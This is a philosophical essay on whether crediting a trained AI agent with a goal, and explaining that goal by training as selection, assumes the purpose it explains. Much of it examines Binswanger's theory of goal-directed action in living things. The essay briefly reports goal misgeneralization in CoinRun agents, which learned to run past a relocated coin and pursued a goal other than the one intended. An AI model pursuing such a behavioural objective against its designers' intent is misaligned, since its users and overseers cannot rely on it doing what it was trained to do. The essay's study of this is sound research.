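# Does Explaining a Trained System's Goals by Selection Assume the Purpose It Is Meant to Explain?

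## The claim and the ways it could be circular

People who build and study artificial intelligence often explain what a trained system does by naming a goal it has. Crediting a system with a goal to explain or predict its behavior is called goal ascription. It falls under teleology, the study of ends, goals, functions and purposes, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle and which philosophers of biology have debated since Darwin. To explain where the goal came from, people usually borrow from biology and say that training selected the system for producing a certain result. Critics reply that this explanation is circular. They argue that "goal" and "selected for" describe what minds do, so anyone who uses these terms has already assumed a mind that wants something.

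An example of such an explanation is "This game-playing agent's objective is to reach the coin, because training selected it for reaching coins." It attributes a goal to the agent and explains that goal by the agent's training history. It could already assume a purpose in attributing the goal, in describing the history, or in the "because" that connects them.

### What the sentence claims

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent (a program that takes actions in an environment) receives the pixels of the screen and outputs a move. It contains an artificial neural network, a long calculation that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the pixels into a probability for each possible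 move. Before training, the weights are more or less random, so the agent's moves are too.

Training changes the weights. The agent plays, and the game returns a number, the training signal, which in CoinRun is 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else. A fixed rule then nudges every weight so that moves which led to more reward than expected become slightly more probable, and moves which led to less become slightly less so. In its simplest form the rule is:

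new weight = old weight + step size × (reward obtained − reward expected) × slope

where the slope is how fast the logarithm of the chosen move's probability rises as that weight rises. Langosco and colleagues used a refinement, Proximal Policy Optimization, which adds a curb on how far one round of updates moves the probabilities. Then the agent plays again, and the rule runs again, many times over. Nobody writes an instruction about coins into the network, and the word "coin" appears nowhere in the arithmetic.

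"Objective" can mean two things. The training objective is what the training signal measures, here coins collected. A goal of the trained system, if it has one, is what the finished network's behaviour tends to bring about, including in levels unlike the ones it trained on. Langosco and colleagues call these the intended objective and the behavioural objective. The two can differ, as they did when agents trained with the coin always at the far right generally ran past it once it was placed elsewhere. As a statement about the training objective, the sample claim is true but uninteresting, because anybody can look up the reward in the game's code. It needs a defence only as a statement about the trained agent, which is how people normally mean it.

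In *Teleology* (2024), Tugby describes a goal-directed system as one that acts in order to bring about a certain end, and he assigns a function to whatever contributes to that end. A household thermostat is arguably goal-directed, and the function of its bimetallic strip is to gauge the temperature. Tugby adds that scientists who talk this way do not imply that every such system is a purposeful agent. But his description includes the phrase "in order to", which he counts as teleological, and he argues against reducing goal-directedness to anything more basic. Anyone who hopes to credit a trained agent with a goal without assuming any purpose will therefore need more than this description.

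The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a well-known formula for functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) gives it as follows: the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts both pump and thump, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. The "because" also excludes lucky usefulness, such as that of noses for holding up glasses. The sample claim has the same form, since it says that the agent's tendency to head for the coin is there because it led to coins, and that the tendency leads to coins. But Wright was defining "function", and the claim is about a goal. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but few people would say that it is trying to circulate blood. The step from a function of the agent's tendencies to a goal of the agent still needs an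 argument.

The word "selected" comes from natural selection. Members of a population vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, their offspring inherit the difference, and those variants become more common. Selected-effect theories interpret Wright's "because" in terms of this process.

Intentionality is easily confused with intending to do something, which is only one instance of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to represent or stand for them. A belief about dinosaurs and a hope for rain both have it. Franz Brentano, who brought the notion into modern philosophy in 1874, noticed that the thinker has to exist but the thing thought of does not. Goals seem similar, since an agent could pursue a coin that it never reaches. Brentano also held that only mental phenomena have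 intentionality. If he was right, and if having a goal is a case of intentionality, then anyone who attributes a goal to the agent either attributes a mind to it or treats the goal as derived from somebody else's mind, as the meaning of written words is derived from the people who use them. This is the most serious form of the circularity charge, and it depends on both assumptions. Tugby gives the example of a knife, which has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. This seems to show that a thing without a mind can be directed at a result that never occurs. A follower of Brentano will answer that the knife is directed at cutting only because of the person who made it.

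### Three complaints under one name

"Circular" can mean that a definition uses the term it defines. "A bargain is anything on sale at a bargain price" doesn't help a reader who does not know what a bargain is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on definitions, gives the traditional test, eliminability: the definition must let a reader turn every sentence that contains the new term into an equivalent sentence without it. A definition can repeat its own term and still pass this test. Mathematicians define powers by the equations m⁰ = 1 and mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ × m. The second has powers on both sides, but it lets us replace 2³ with 2² × 2, and repeating the step leads to 2⁰, which is 1. A definition of "goal" may likewise mention simpler goals, as long as the simplest ones are defined without mentioning goals.

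Some circular definitions settle certain cases even though the defined term can't be eliminated from them. The same entry gives an example in which a thing is G if and only if it is Socrates, or it is Plato and is G, or it is Aristotle and is not G. It follows that Socrates is G and the Eiffel Tower is not. For Plato, a reader who assumes either answer can derive that same answer. For Aristotle, either assumption leads to its opposite. A circular account of "goal" would probably behave like this. It would give the right answers for people and pebbles, where everyone already agreed, but it would fail in the disputed case of a trained agent, because readers could derive only what they had assumed.

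An explanation can be circular even when no one is offering a definition. The doctor in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* explains that a drug puts people to sleep through its "dormitive virtue", which just means its power to put people to sleep. Allen, a philosopher, and Bekoff, who studies animal behaviour, conclude in their 1995 survey *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior* that a causal explanation must specify the cause and the effect independently. They think the standard use of functions in biology meets this requirement. Anatomists identify a heart by its form before asking what it does, so it is informative to learn that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and not because they make a thumping sound.

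The sample claim can fail this test. If a speaker uses "its objective is X" to mean only "training selected it for X", the claim becomes "training selected it for reaching coins because training selected it for reaching coins". To avoid this circularity, the speaker has to say what having the goal consists in without referring to training, perhaps by describing how the agent moves when somebody shifts the coin, and then use the training history to explain it. A speaker who defines goals by their history can still use that history to explain why the behaviour exists, but not to explain, beyond the definition itself, why the behaviour counts as pursuing a goal.

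A different complaint is that the explanation relies on a process that already involves purpose. Suppose that a rock on a desk, an example from Allen and Bekoff, serves as a paperweight because someone put it there to hold the papers down. The person's purpose explains the rock's, and the explanation is a good one. Darwin gave a similar explanation in a letter to his German translator, Heinrich Georg Bronn, quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, when he wrote that people improved the English racehorse by selecting faster and faster individuals. Nobody complains that this fails to explain racehorses' speed just because breeders wanted fast horses.

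An earlier purpose does defeat a more ambitious claim, that selection produces goals where there was no purpose before. The philosopher Ruth Millikan needs this claim because she wants to explain beliefs and intentions as a kind of biological function. Allen and Bekoff remark that her account would be "blatantly circular" if biological functions depended on minds in turn. People who say that training gave an agent its goal do not always make clear which sort of explanation they are offering. The circularity complaint does not apply if they mean that engineers wanted coins and trained the agent accordingly, which is the sort of explanation Darwin gave for racehorses. But if they mean that purpose arose in the agent from a process that had none, they have to show that the process had none, and the engineers' own purposes make that difficult.

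The complaint people make most readily, that we learned the concept of selection from conscious purpose, is also the weakest. The word for a river's mouth presumably came from faces, but geographers who use it don't assume that rivers eat. Critics told Darwin that "selection" implies conscious choice in the animals that change, and even that it could not apply to plants, since plants have no volition. His answer appears in *On the Origin of Species* from 1861 on, as Darwin Online's comparison of the editions shows. He granted that the term was, taken literally, a misnomer (from 1869, "a false term"), and asked who had ever objected to chemists speaking of the elective affinities of the elements, or to an author speaking of the attraction of gravity. He said that natural selection implied only the preservation of variations that occur and are beneficial.

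He was right about this. A word's origin in talk of conscious purpose does not by itself undermine its later use. Robert Cummins makes the same point about functions in a footnote that Allen and Bekoff quote. He says that talk of functions may have begun with the intentions of designers and users, but the analysis that scientists now favour makes no reference to them. Darwin did object to some words, though. The first French edition had "élection naturelle", and he insisted on "sélection" in the second because he thought that "élection" implied deliberate choice. If a word was first used for conscious purposes, that is a reason to check what it still implies. For example, a speaker might infer from the agent's "goal" that the agent would be disappointed to miss the coin. That inference holds only for conscious beings, so a speaker who relies on it has a problem with what "goal" means now,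 whatever the word's history.

### Purpose in biology, with minds and without

Biologists and philosophers of biology have long had this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four reasons that the biologist Ernst Mayr gave for the lasting distrust of teleology: it seems to require a special life-force, to let the future cause the present, to conflict with mechanistic explanation, and to find the work of a mind where there is none. The last reason is at issue here, and the division behind it goes back to Plato and Aristotle. Plato traced purpose in nature to a divine craftsman who modelled the world on an external good, so purpose depended on a mind, whereas Aristotle placed the end of a living thing's development within the living thing.

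The modern names are teleomentalism and teleonaturalism. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, teleomentalists take psychological intentions, goals and purposes as "the primary model" for teleology in biology. Allen and Bekoff divide teleomentalists into three groups. Some think purpose-talk about organisms is literally true because of a creator's purposes, some think it is true only of organisms with enough psychology of their own, and the rest treat it as metaphor. The sample claim can be read in the same three ways. The goal could be the engineers', it could belong to a mind that the agent has, or the sentence could be a figure of speech. The large difference from biology is that a trained agent certainly has outside designers, and one can ask them what they wanted. This makes the designer reading, which most biologists gave up with creationism,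 the least far-fetched one for software.

Teleonaturalists look for non-mental facts about organisms that make statements about function or purpose true, but they disagree about which facts do this. In 1943 Norbert Wiener and colleagues proposed negative feedback, in which a system corrects itself according to its distance from some state. Cummins defines a part's function by what it contributes to a capacity of the whole, regardless of history. Organisational theorists say that a heart has its function because it helps keep the body going, which in turn keeps the heart going. According to the older version of the entry, the mainstream view is that natural selection best explains most uses of teleological notions in biology. The phrase "because training selected it" in the sample claim relies on this kind of explanation. A feedback theorist could attribute a goal to the agent without considering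 how it was trained. So if the appeal to selection fails, it does not follow that the agent has no goal or that only minds have goals.

The majority opinion among biologists helps less than it might seem. Allen and Bekoff call teleonaturalism the only viable view, on the ground that certain statements about the functions of ants' behaviour are literally true and entail nothing about psychological intentions. Lowell Nissen, the teleomentalist they are answering, denies this. He holds that such statements imply a mind that is not there, and that this is why biologists keep quarrelling over them. The argument from ants persuades only people who already take the biologists' statements literally. Nissen must declare a great deal of successful biology false or figurative, which counts against his view. This objection is much weaker for trained agents, because no comparable body of settled science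 depends on taking their goals literally. A person could therefore be a teleonaturalist about hearts and remain unpersuaded by the sample claim.

### The checks in order

Purpose could enter the claim at six points. Each is worth examining only if the one before it has not already defeated the claim.

1. The concept of a goal. The philosopher Harry Binswanger understands goal-directed causation in nature by analogy with conscious purpose and yet applies it to living things without consciousness, so his account is a good place to test this. The claim fails here if nobody can say what it is for an unconscious thing to have a goal except in terms of goals and wants, in a chain that never ends in anything else.

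2. Selection for an effect. The claim fails if "selected for reaching coins", as opposed to anything else that went along with reaching them, makes sense only when some chooser had the coins in view.

3. Training as selection. Natural selection may pass the previous check and training still be something else, since the update rule adjusts one network bit by bit while selection sorts a varied population. The claim fails if that difference removes whatever made "selected for" an explanation.

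4. The trainers. Somebody decided that the coin was worth 10. The claim fails, as a claim about the agent, if that person's wish is all that makes the coin a goal, just as someone's wish is all that makes the rock a paperweight.

5. The trained system. A speaker may simply have read the training objective into the network. The claim fails if the agent competently pursues something else once the coin and the end of the level come apart. A claim that fails in this way is false, and it would be false even if every word in it were free of circularity.

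6. The observer. Kant thought, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the purpose people see in nature is only apparent and comes from the limits of their own understanding. The claim fails if the goal is one convenient description among several that predict the agent's play equally well, and nothing in the agent favours it over the others.

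## How Binswanger explains goals without consciousness

Harry Binswanger holds that plants act for goals but target-seeking torpedoes do not. He developed this view in his 1973 doctoral dissertation at Columbia University and published it in 1990 as a book, *The Biological Basis of Teleological Concepts*. ARU Press reissued the book on June 1, 2025, and Ben Bayer (2025) introduced the new edition in New Ideal, the Ayn Rand Institute's journal, with an excerpt from the first chapter. Binswanger's *Life-Based Teleology and the Foundations of Ethics*, published in The Monist in 1992, gives a shorter version of the argument and uses it to defend Ayn Rand's ethics.

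Binswanger is a follower of Rand, a novelist and philosopher who called her system Objectivism. In 1994 and 1995, members of an internet discussion group on Objectivism reviewed his book chapter by chapter. The reviewers shorten its title to BBTC and quote its definitions with page numbers. They mostly share its general outlook, but several reject its central argument.

Rand had already described the circulation of the blood as goal-directed. In a passage included in the Ayn Rand Institute's online entry *goal directed action*, she explained that she meant only that such automatic functions result in the preservation of the organism's life, and she denied that the term implied any teleological principle in insentient nature. Binswanger thinks that an action is goal-directed only if its benefit also helps to cause it. He therefore has to explain how a benefit can help to cause an action that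 comes before it.

### Widening a concept

Binswanger's method is to widen an existing concept. In his Introduction, which Capitalism Magazine's *Books* (2002) quotes at length, he compares "goal-directed action" with "animal". Aristotle defined animals by their power to move about and to sense things. Biologists now define them by a more basic feature, living on organic matter from other organisms, so sponges and corals count as animals too. Biologists could include sponges without discovering that they move about. Binswanger hopes to do the same with goals. He starts from human purposes, looks for a feature of them more basic than foresight, and counts anything else with that feature as goal-directed.

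Minto (1994), in *BBTC, Chapter 2*, sets out the procedure in four steps. The first is to recognise that we get the idea of acting for an end from our own conscious behaviour. The second is to ask how purposeful action comes about, and the third is to compare the unconscious actions of living things with purposeful action and with inanimate processes. The last is to find a property that purposeful and unconscious actions share and that explains their likeness. Khawaja (1995), in *BBTC, Chapter 5*, describes this as abstracting consciousness away from purposeful action to see what remains. The method could fail, because nothing of interest might remain.

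In *The Biological Basis of Teleological Concepts*, excerpted in New Ideal, Binswanger traces all talk of goals to people's experience of their own deliberate acts. He thinks that young children and early peoples explain everything by purposes, taking a storm to mean that the clouds are angry, and that the idea of a purely physical cause comes later. This history is largely conjecture, but his argument depends only on the less contentious point that a person acting on a purpose is the clearest case of goal-directed action.

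Radcliffe (1994), in *BBTC, Chapter 3*, quotes a definition on which an action is purposeful when the agent's desire for some expected consequence causes it. This takes both a desire and a belief. A man who goes to Stratford to see a play wants to see it and believes that going there will make that possible. He would be acting purposefully even if his belief were false because the theatre had burned down the night before. Both mental states exist before he sets out, so no future event has to cause his action. Philosophers call whatever brings a change about its efficient cause, and the end that it serves its final cause. Binswanger regards "in order to see a play" and "because I wanted to see a play" as two perspectives on the same facts, in which the efficient causes alone produce the action.

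Radcliffe notices an inconsistency here. Binswanger also allows, on page 33, that some purposeful human actions involve no desire, and Radcliffe takes him to mean actions done from duty. Radcliffe would rather say that the dutiful person desires to do his duty. That seems better for Binswanger too, since his definition would otherwise exclude some of the purposeful actions it is meant to cover.

Animals can have purposes too. A hungry dog sees or smells food, associates it with the pleasure of eating, and goes to eat it, without any concept of hunger or food. Binswanger calls this a perceptual purpose, to distinguish it from the conceptual purposes of people. But he uses "purpose" only for conscious action, so to him an unconscious purpose is a contradiction. His wider term is "goal-directed," and he has to show how far beyond conscious action it extends.

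Binswanger sorts processes into three classes. Conscious actions are those that an organism's consciousness starts and guides, as the sight and scent of a rabbit start and guide a dog's chase. Vegetative actions are actions of a living thing that consciousness neither starts nor guides, such as the healing of a wound, which continues just as well while the patient sleeps. The rest are inanimate processes, such as thunderstorms. The line between conscious and vegetative action is not sharp. Dale (1994), in *BBTC, Chapter 1*, reports Binswanger's examples of actions that cross it. An infant has to work at standing up while an adult does it without thinking, and a yogi can learn through practice to control his heartbeat. Binswanger says his thesis needs only some clear cases of each kind.

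Conscious actions can have ends, and in Binswanger's view inanimate processes have none. Vegetative action is hard to place because it resembles both. A heart, like a thundercloud, is not conscious, but it belongs to a living thing, and people naturally say that it beats in order to move the blood. Vitalists would settle the question by supposing a special life-force, which Binswanger rejects. According to Minto, he agrees with the mechanists, who deny that plants have goals, about what goes on inside a plant, and disagrees only about whether it amounts to pursuing a goal. He considers goal-directedness an emergent property, one that an organism can have as a whole although none of its parts has it.

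A vegetative action has to meet three conditions to count as goal-directed. Binswanger takes each of them from purposeful action and removes the consciousness:

1. The action is self-generated.
2. Its result has value-significance for the agent, which is to say that the result makes a difference to the one who acts.
3. That value-significance causes the action.

### An action of the organism's own

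A desire can cause only what the agent does. Ray (1994), in *BBTC, Chapter 4*, describes a diver who wants to be in a lake and throws himself off a cliff. His desire causes the jump, but gravity causes the fall, and he would still fall if he changed his mind halfway down. Ray also imagines a paralysed woman, unable to communicate, who longs to attend a seminar and whose carer happens to drive her there. Her desire is fulfilled, but it did not cause the trip. So an action must come from the agent to be purposeful, and Binswanger needs a version of this requirement that applies without consciousness.

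Binswanger's definition of self-generated action, on page 48, has three parts. The immediate energy for the process comes from a source inside the body and integral to it, the organism as a whole can use that energy in different ways, and some mechanism controls which way the organism uses it. A leaf tumbling in the wind fails the first condition because the wind supplies the energy, and the harder it blows, the more the leaf moves. A compressed spring contains the energy it releases, but has no mechanism for directing that energy to one use or another. In self-generated action, unlike the leaf's movement, the size of the trigger does not indicate the size of the response, so a faint smell of rabbit can set a large dog running.

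The heartbeat meets this condition. Heart muscle cells get their energy from respiration, the breakdown of sugar and other fuel inside the cell, and respiration also powers digestion, movement and thought. A small group of cells in the heart's wall sets the rhythm with a weak electrical signal, which releases the energy for each beat but doesn't supply it. Nerves and hormones speed up or slow the rhythm according to what the body is doing.

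Ray questions how Binswanger can count chemical reactions as merely mechanical but respiration, which consists of them, as self-generated. His reason is apparently that the organism orders the reactions so elaborately, which makes the difference a matter of degree. Dale's summary of the first chapter supports this reading. It places one-step chemical reactions at the bottom of a scale, as not teleological, and many-step metabolism just above them, as teleological. If the difference is one of degree, the first condition, self-generation, can't do much to separate teleological processes from others, and the separation must depend mostly on the other two conditions. A torpedo, for example, carries its own fuel and steering mechanism. The fuel arguably serves too few uses to count, but it would be strange if that were the whole difference between a torpedo and a plant.

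### A result that matters to the one who acts

When people act on a purpose, the result matters to them, and they feel this as desire. A plant presumably feels nothing, so Binswanger uses survival to explain how a result can matter to it. He calls an organism's existence conditional because it stays alive only by acting. It therefore has needs, which are conditions it must satisfy by its own action to continue existing. A rock has no needs in this sense, because it can continue to exist without doing anything.

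The idea comes from Rand, who wrote in a passage reprinted by the Ayn Rand Institute that only a living organism faces the alternative of life or death, and that only to a living thing can anything be good or evil. Khawaja reconstructs Binswanger's argument for it on pages 58 to 61. Value reduces to needs, needs reduce to what survival requires, and survival is always the survival of a particular organism, so values and goals are always values and goals for that organism. This leads to a definition on page 64, by which a condition is a goal if it is "sought for the sake of" its power to meet the acting organism's requirements for survival. Since "sought" and "for the sake of" already express purpose, the third condition will have to replace them.

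Khawaja asks how good the evidence is for reducing value to need and need to survival. The evidence is poor if the reduction is meant as a general claim about how people use the words, since four people need a pack of cards to play bridge but don't need one to survive. The argument works better as a proposal about the only kind of need that an unconscious thing could have.

A chain of goals that each serve another goal has to stop somewhere, and for Binswanger it stops at life. Khawaja illustrates this with an amoeba, which moves, feeds and excretes. These activities are its life, not support for something separate called life, and by carrying them out properly the amoeba remains able to carry them out. Life is therefore both the means and the end. This makes the account attractive, because the series ends without anyone having to want the amoeba to live.

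The second condition distinguishes the heart's pumping from the sounds it makes. Check Your Premises quotes a passage in which Binswanger says that circulation is the heartbeat's goal or function partly because it benefits the organism's life and the sounds do not, and denies that a stone-gathering robot has a goal because nothing singles out one of its results in this way. The torpedo also fails this condition, because hitting a ship does nothing to keep a torpedo in existence.

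Dale (1995), in *BBTC, Chapter 8*, reports Binswanger's answer, on pages 129 to 135, to the possible objection that "value-significance" covers two different things, a felt desire and an unfelt benefit. Binswanger argues that desire evolved because it had survival value, so felt significance is an offshoot of the unfelt kind. What gives an animal pleasure is mostly what its life requires. He attributes exceptions, such as tuna for cats and alcohol for people, to things outside the environment to which the species adapted. But Dale points out that people have had alcohol around for as long as they have eaten fermenting fruit.

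The reasoning has a more serious problem than the exceptions, which is that two things can share an origin without being the same. Even if feathers first spread because they kept animals warm, flying is not a way of keeping warm. Still, Binswanger needs only a limited similarity. When a person desires something, and when a sleeper's heart beats, one result among many makes a difference to the agent, and the second condition requires nothing more. This similarity matters only if that difference also explains why the agent acts.

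### How a result can cause the action that produces it

Circulation comes after the heartbeat that produces it. A person can think of a result before acting, but a heart has no thoughts, so the third condition is the hardest to meet. Binswanger appeals to earlier beats to try to meet it.

Binswanger distinguishes two sorts of cause, as Enright (1995) explains in *BBTC, Chapter 6*. The proximate causes of a vegetative action are its fuel, the "directive mechanism" that controls the use of the fuel, and the stimulus that triggers the action. The ultimate cause is whatever brought the fuel and the mechanism into existence. Both sorts are efficient causes, and neither lies in the future. Binswanger's full condition, on page 88, is that an action is teleological if it is self-generated and the mechanism behind it owes its existence, organization, fuel and "terms of operation" (what will and will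 not set it off) to the survival benefit that past instances of the goal gave the organism in similar circumstances. A shorter version, on page 117, appears in Thomas (1995), in *BBTC, Chapter 7*: an action is goal-directed if it is self-generated and its cause is "the survival value of past instances of its goal".

Past benefits can have this effect in two ways. The first, which Binswanger calls ontogenetic selection, takes place within one life. An animal's heart is beating now partly because its earlier beats kept the animal and its heart alive. The second, genetic selection, takes place across generations. Animals whose hearts moved blood lived long enough to have offspring, which inherited the genes for such hearts. Binswanger treats both as natural selection. This is a broader use of the term than most biologists would accept, because nothing varies or spreads through a population when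 a single animal goes on living.

He draws the result as a "causal spiral", which Thomas writes out in a line:

action 1 → goal 1 → survival 1 → action 2 → goal 2 → …

Beat 1 of the heart moves blood, which carries oxygen to the body and keeps the animal alive, so its heart can produce beat 2. Some of that oxygen reaches the heart muscle through its own arteries and helps fuel the next beat. Each beat also makes a sound, but nothing later in the sequence depends on it. An animal could survive with a silent heart, but not with one that thumped without moving blood. The process requires no foresight, and because beat 1 and beat 2 are separate events, nothing has to cause itself. Binswanger's reasoning has much in common with Wright's analysis of functions, but he adds the requirement of survival.

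Minto objects that this is still only a complicated form of mechanical causation, and that calling it teleological adds nothing. He quotes Binswanger's statement in the Monist article that the difference between the two is "only one of perspective". Minto thinks this sounds like Ernest Nagel, who supervised Binswanger's dissertation and thought one could reword teleological explanations as ordinary ones without losing any content.

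Binswanger's phrase makes his theory look weaker than it is. The teleological explanation does add history to the mechanical one, though not a further kind of cause. A complete description of the fuel, the mechanism and the trigger would explain how a heart beats now without mentioning any ancestor. The teleological explanation refers to earlier events to explain why the mechanism exists at all. Binswanger makes a similar point about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce the energy-carrying molecule ATP. Thomas quotes him as holding that any causal account of why mitochondria continue to exist has to mention what their ATP contributed to survival in the past. Thomas adds that we might one day simulate a bacterium from physics and chemistry alone, but the persistence of bacteria would still need explaining at this higher level.

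### Whether a past result can be a present goal

In the chapter that Dale reviews, Binswanger argues that a goal can have its causes in the past, because a purpose can. People normally think of a goal as something still to be achieved, so a heartbeat caused by past circulation may not seem directed at anything. Binswanger replies that this objection would do away with purposes altogether. A student preparing for an examination acts on her present desire and expectation, since next month's pass does not exist yet and cannot move her. On page 122, Binswanger traces this desire and expectation to what she has extrapolated from similar actions and their effects in the past.

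Dale objects that a person trying to solve a new kind of problem may have a goal quite unlike any earlier state of affairs, and he insists that the future state motivates such a person. Binswanger is right about causes, since a state that may never come about cannot make anything happen. But Dale has noticed that the person's desire, though it comes from the past, is about the future, and Binswanger's reply leaves this out. The desire has the intentionality that Brentano described, and it can be about a result that has never occurred. Binswanger explains new goals by how things the person perceived earlier affected the mind, which Enright calls hand-waving. His sketch is reasonable enough for people, who can combine old ideas into new ones. Hearts cannot do this, so the only future result that can count as the goal of a heartbeat is one more instance of what earlier beats produced.

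This account allows an action to fail to reach its goal. When a clot blocks an artery, the heart goes on beating, and circulation is still the goal of the beat, because earlier beats produced circulation, which kept the heart in existence. But a vegetative action can only have a goal that some of its predecessors reached, so the analogy with conscious purpose holds for the order of causes but not for new goals.

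Enright's main objection begins with the first occurrence of a vegetative action, which had no past instances to cause it. She asks whether it was an accident, and whether the whole history of life is one long series of happy accidents. Binswanger's definition does imply that a first occurrence has no goal, however useful it turns out to be. Darwin's theory likewise separates the appearance of a variant from its spread, and only the spread depends on the good the variant does. Enright thinks an eye is too complex to have come from a long series of chance mutations. It would be if chance had to assemble the whole eye, but selection keeps slight improvements as they arise, and later ones build on them.

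Selection within a lifetime may also shorten the period without a goal. Suppose a mutation gave an animal a new way of pumping blood. The first stroke would have no goal, but it would help keep the animal alive, so its benefit would be among the causes of the second stroke. The second stroke would therefore qualify as having a goal on Binswanger's short definition. His longer definition seems to exclude it, because the organization of the new pump would still be due to the mutation and not to any benefit. The two definitions agree about actions that an animal performs only once, such as breaking out of an egg. Only the success of ancestors can count in these cases, so the first chick to use a new method had no goal in doing so, even if its movements were exactly like those of its descendants. Most people would find this odd, but anyone who makes goals depend on history has to accept it.

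Enright proposes that vegetative actions always aim at the organism's present needs. A plant under a rock grows in one direction and then another until it reaches the light, and it needs light the whole time, so the proposal needs no appeal to the past. But it does not explain why the growth counts as an attempt to meet that need rather than growth that happens to meet it. Binswanger answers this by appealing to past benefits.

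### Survival or reproduction

The standard of survival causes more trouble. In *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, a 2009 dissertation that also tries to derive values from evolution, Felis argues that natural selection has a single criterion, reproductive success. He imagines entities and assumes only that they copy themselves, with occasional errors and at a limited speed. Even with unlimited space and resources, those that copied themselves slightly faster would come to vastly outnumber the others.

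Suppose that one kind of entity doubles its numbers every 10 hours and another every 11 hours, and that we start with one of each. After 110 hours, the first kind has doubled 11 times and numbers 2,048, while the second has doubled 10 times and numbers 1,024. None of them has died, so differences in survival played no part in the first kind's lead.

According to Thomas, Binswanger accounts for reproduction by arguing that whatever helped an organism's ancestors to reproduce contributed to the organism's existence, and so to its survival. Thomas thinks this works surprisingly well, but he is unsure whether it can account for ageing. He supposes that the body's repair mechanisms shut down after the age of reproduction so that the old do not compete with the young, which would mean that organisms have a built-in process that works against their own survival. Binswanger can answer this doubt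 fairly easily, because most evolutionary biologists explain ageing differently. They think selection does little to prevent harm that strikes late in life, when most animals in the wild have already bred or died of something else. On that view, ageing is a breakdown and has no goal that Binswanger needs to explain.

Dale's example of sex is harder to deal with. Mating uses up resources and exposes animals to danger, giving birth can kill the mother, and caring for the young takes still more from the parents. Pacific salmon are an extreme case. They stop eating, turn much of their bodily reserves into eggs or sperm, spawn, and die. Making eggs is a vegetative action if anything is, and it seems obviously goal-directed. Yet it doesn't help the salmon that makes them survive, and it didn't help her ancestors survive either. It brought their descendants into existence. If Binswanger counts this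 as a survival benefit to the organism, he is saying that a salmon benefits from actions that took place before it existed. He introduced the second condition to pick out a result that matters to the one who acts, and it no longer does that if the ancestors acted and only their descendants gained.

Binswanger could give up survival and take reproduction as the standard, as Felis does. His account of the heartbeat would change little, since hearts help animals breed by keeping them alive. But he would lose his reason for saying that results matter to unconscious things, which was that a plant, for example, would die without them. No plant dies for lack of offspring. Under the new standard, a result would be a goal if it explained why there are now more things of the kind that produced it. This requires much less than mattering to someone, and it is no longer clear why only living things could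 meet it.

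## Whether a goal defined by analogy with purpose presupposes purpose

Binswanger's definitions of goal-directed action and of a goal depend on each other. The shorter definition of goal-directed action, which Thomas quotes, traces the action to the survival value that "its goal" had in the past. The definition of a goal, which Khawaja quotes, describes a condition "sought for the sake of" what it does for survival. Seeking one thing for the sake of another is acting for a goal, so this definition relies on the idea of goal-directed action.

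### Rewriting the definitions

The fault may be only in the wording. Minto quotes a remark from page 23 in which Binswanger says that terms such as "goal-directed action" are definable without teleological language. If so, a neutral phrase such as "effect E" should be able to replace "its goal":

An action is directed at E if it is self-generated and the survival value of past instances of E causes it.

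This wording is still not quite right, because it drops the word "its", which tied the goal to the action. Past sunshine helped keep a tree alive, so the survival value of that sunshine is among the causes of the tree's root growth today, and the new wording implies that the roots are growing for sunshine. The definition therefore has to add that earlier actions of the same kind produced E. This rules out sunshine, which root growth has never produced, but still allows a supply of water, which it often has.

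"Survival value" needs attention too, since people ordinarily value things by wanting them. Binswanger needs only a comparison between two chances, with everything else the same:

chance of staying alive with E > chance of staying alive without E

A tree that takes up water is likelier to live through a dry summer than the same tree without water, whether or not anyone cares. That leaves "causes". Binswanger's longer definition, on page 88, explains that the benefit accounts for the mechanism behind the action. With all these changes made, an organism's action is directed at E when:

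1. the organism powers the action from within, and a mechanism in it controls the action;
2. earlier actions of the same kind, by the organism or its ancestors, produced E;
3. E improved their chances of staying alive;
4. the mechanism exists, and responds to the triggers that it does, partly as a result.

A goal is then any E that stands in this relation to an action. "Goal" is now an abbreviation, and a reader can replace it with the four clauses in any sentence about a plant or a heart, as the test of eliminability requires.

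Much of the original account survives. The heartbeat is still directed at circulation rather than the thump, even when a clot blocks the artery, and the statement still explains why the heart exists. Rand's explanation of "goal-directed", in the Ayn Rand Institute's entry, also makes no reference to purpose, but it mentions only the result of an action, so it doesn't explain why the thing that acts exists.

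The four clauses leave out most of what "sought" suggests. Someone who seeks a lost key will try another drawer when the first is empty, but the clauses do not imply that an organism will do anything similar. Some plants do grow around obstacles, but that does not follow from the clauses. "Failure" is also shorthand. A heart that pumps against a clot fails only in the sense that this beat does not do what past beats did to account for the heart's existence.

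The rewriting also leaves out some purposeful action, the case Binswanger started from. Radcliffe gives the example of a fundamentalist who refuses to wear cotton mixed with polyester because he believes this will help save his soul. Binswanger counts this as purposeful action, and therefore as goal-directed. But no earlier salvation helped this man or his ancestors stay alive. If the short definition is meant to cover all goal-directed action, as its wording suggests, then removing the purpose-words makes it exclude an action that obviously has a purpose.

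### Felt and unfelt significance

To include the believer, Binswanger has to return to his broader term, "value-significance", which covers both the believer's desire and a plant's survival benefit. He also has to show that these are the same thing in two forms. Dale thinks Binswanger instead uses one term in two senses.

Binswanger replies that desire evolved because it aids survival. If he is right, the believer's capacity for desire exists because of past survival benefits, and his refusal might then meet the four clauses, but they would give it the wrong goal. The capacity for desire helped animals survive by leading them to things like food, water and shelter, whereas the believer wants salvation. Explaining why desire evolved therefore does not explain what any particular desire is for.

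One of Binswanger's own examples widens the gap. He allows, on page 127, that a man can place moral value on an action he expects to reduce his total long-range pleasure. Dale adds that desires seem to match survival needs less closely as minds become more complex. He gives the example of graduate school, since people can put off gratification for years.

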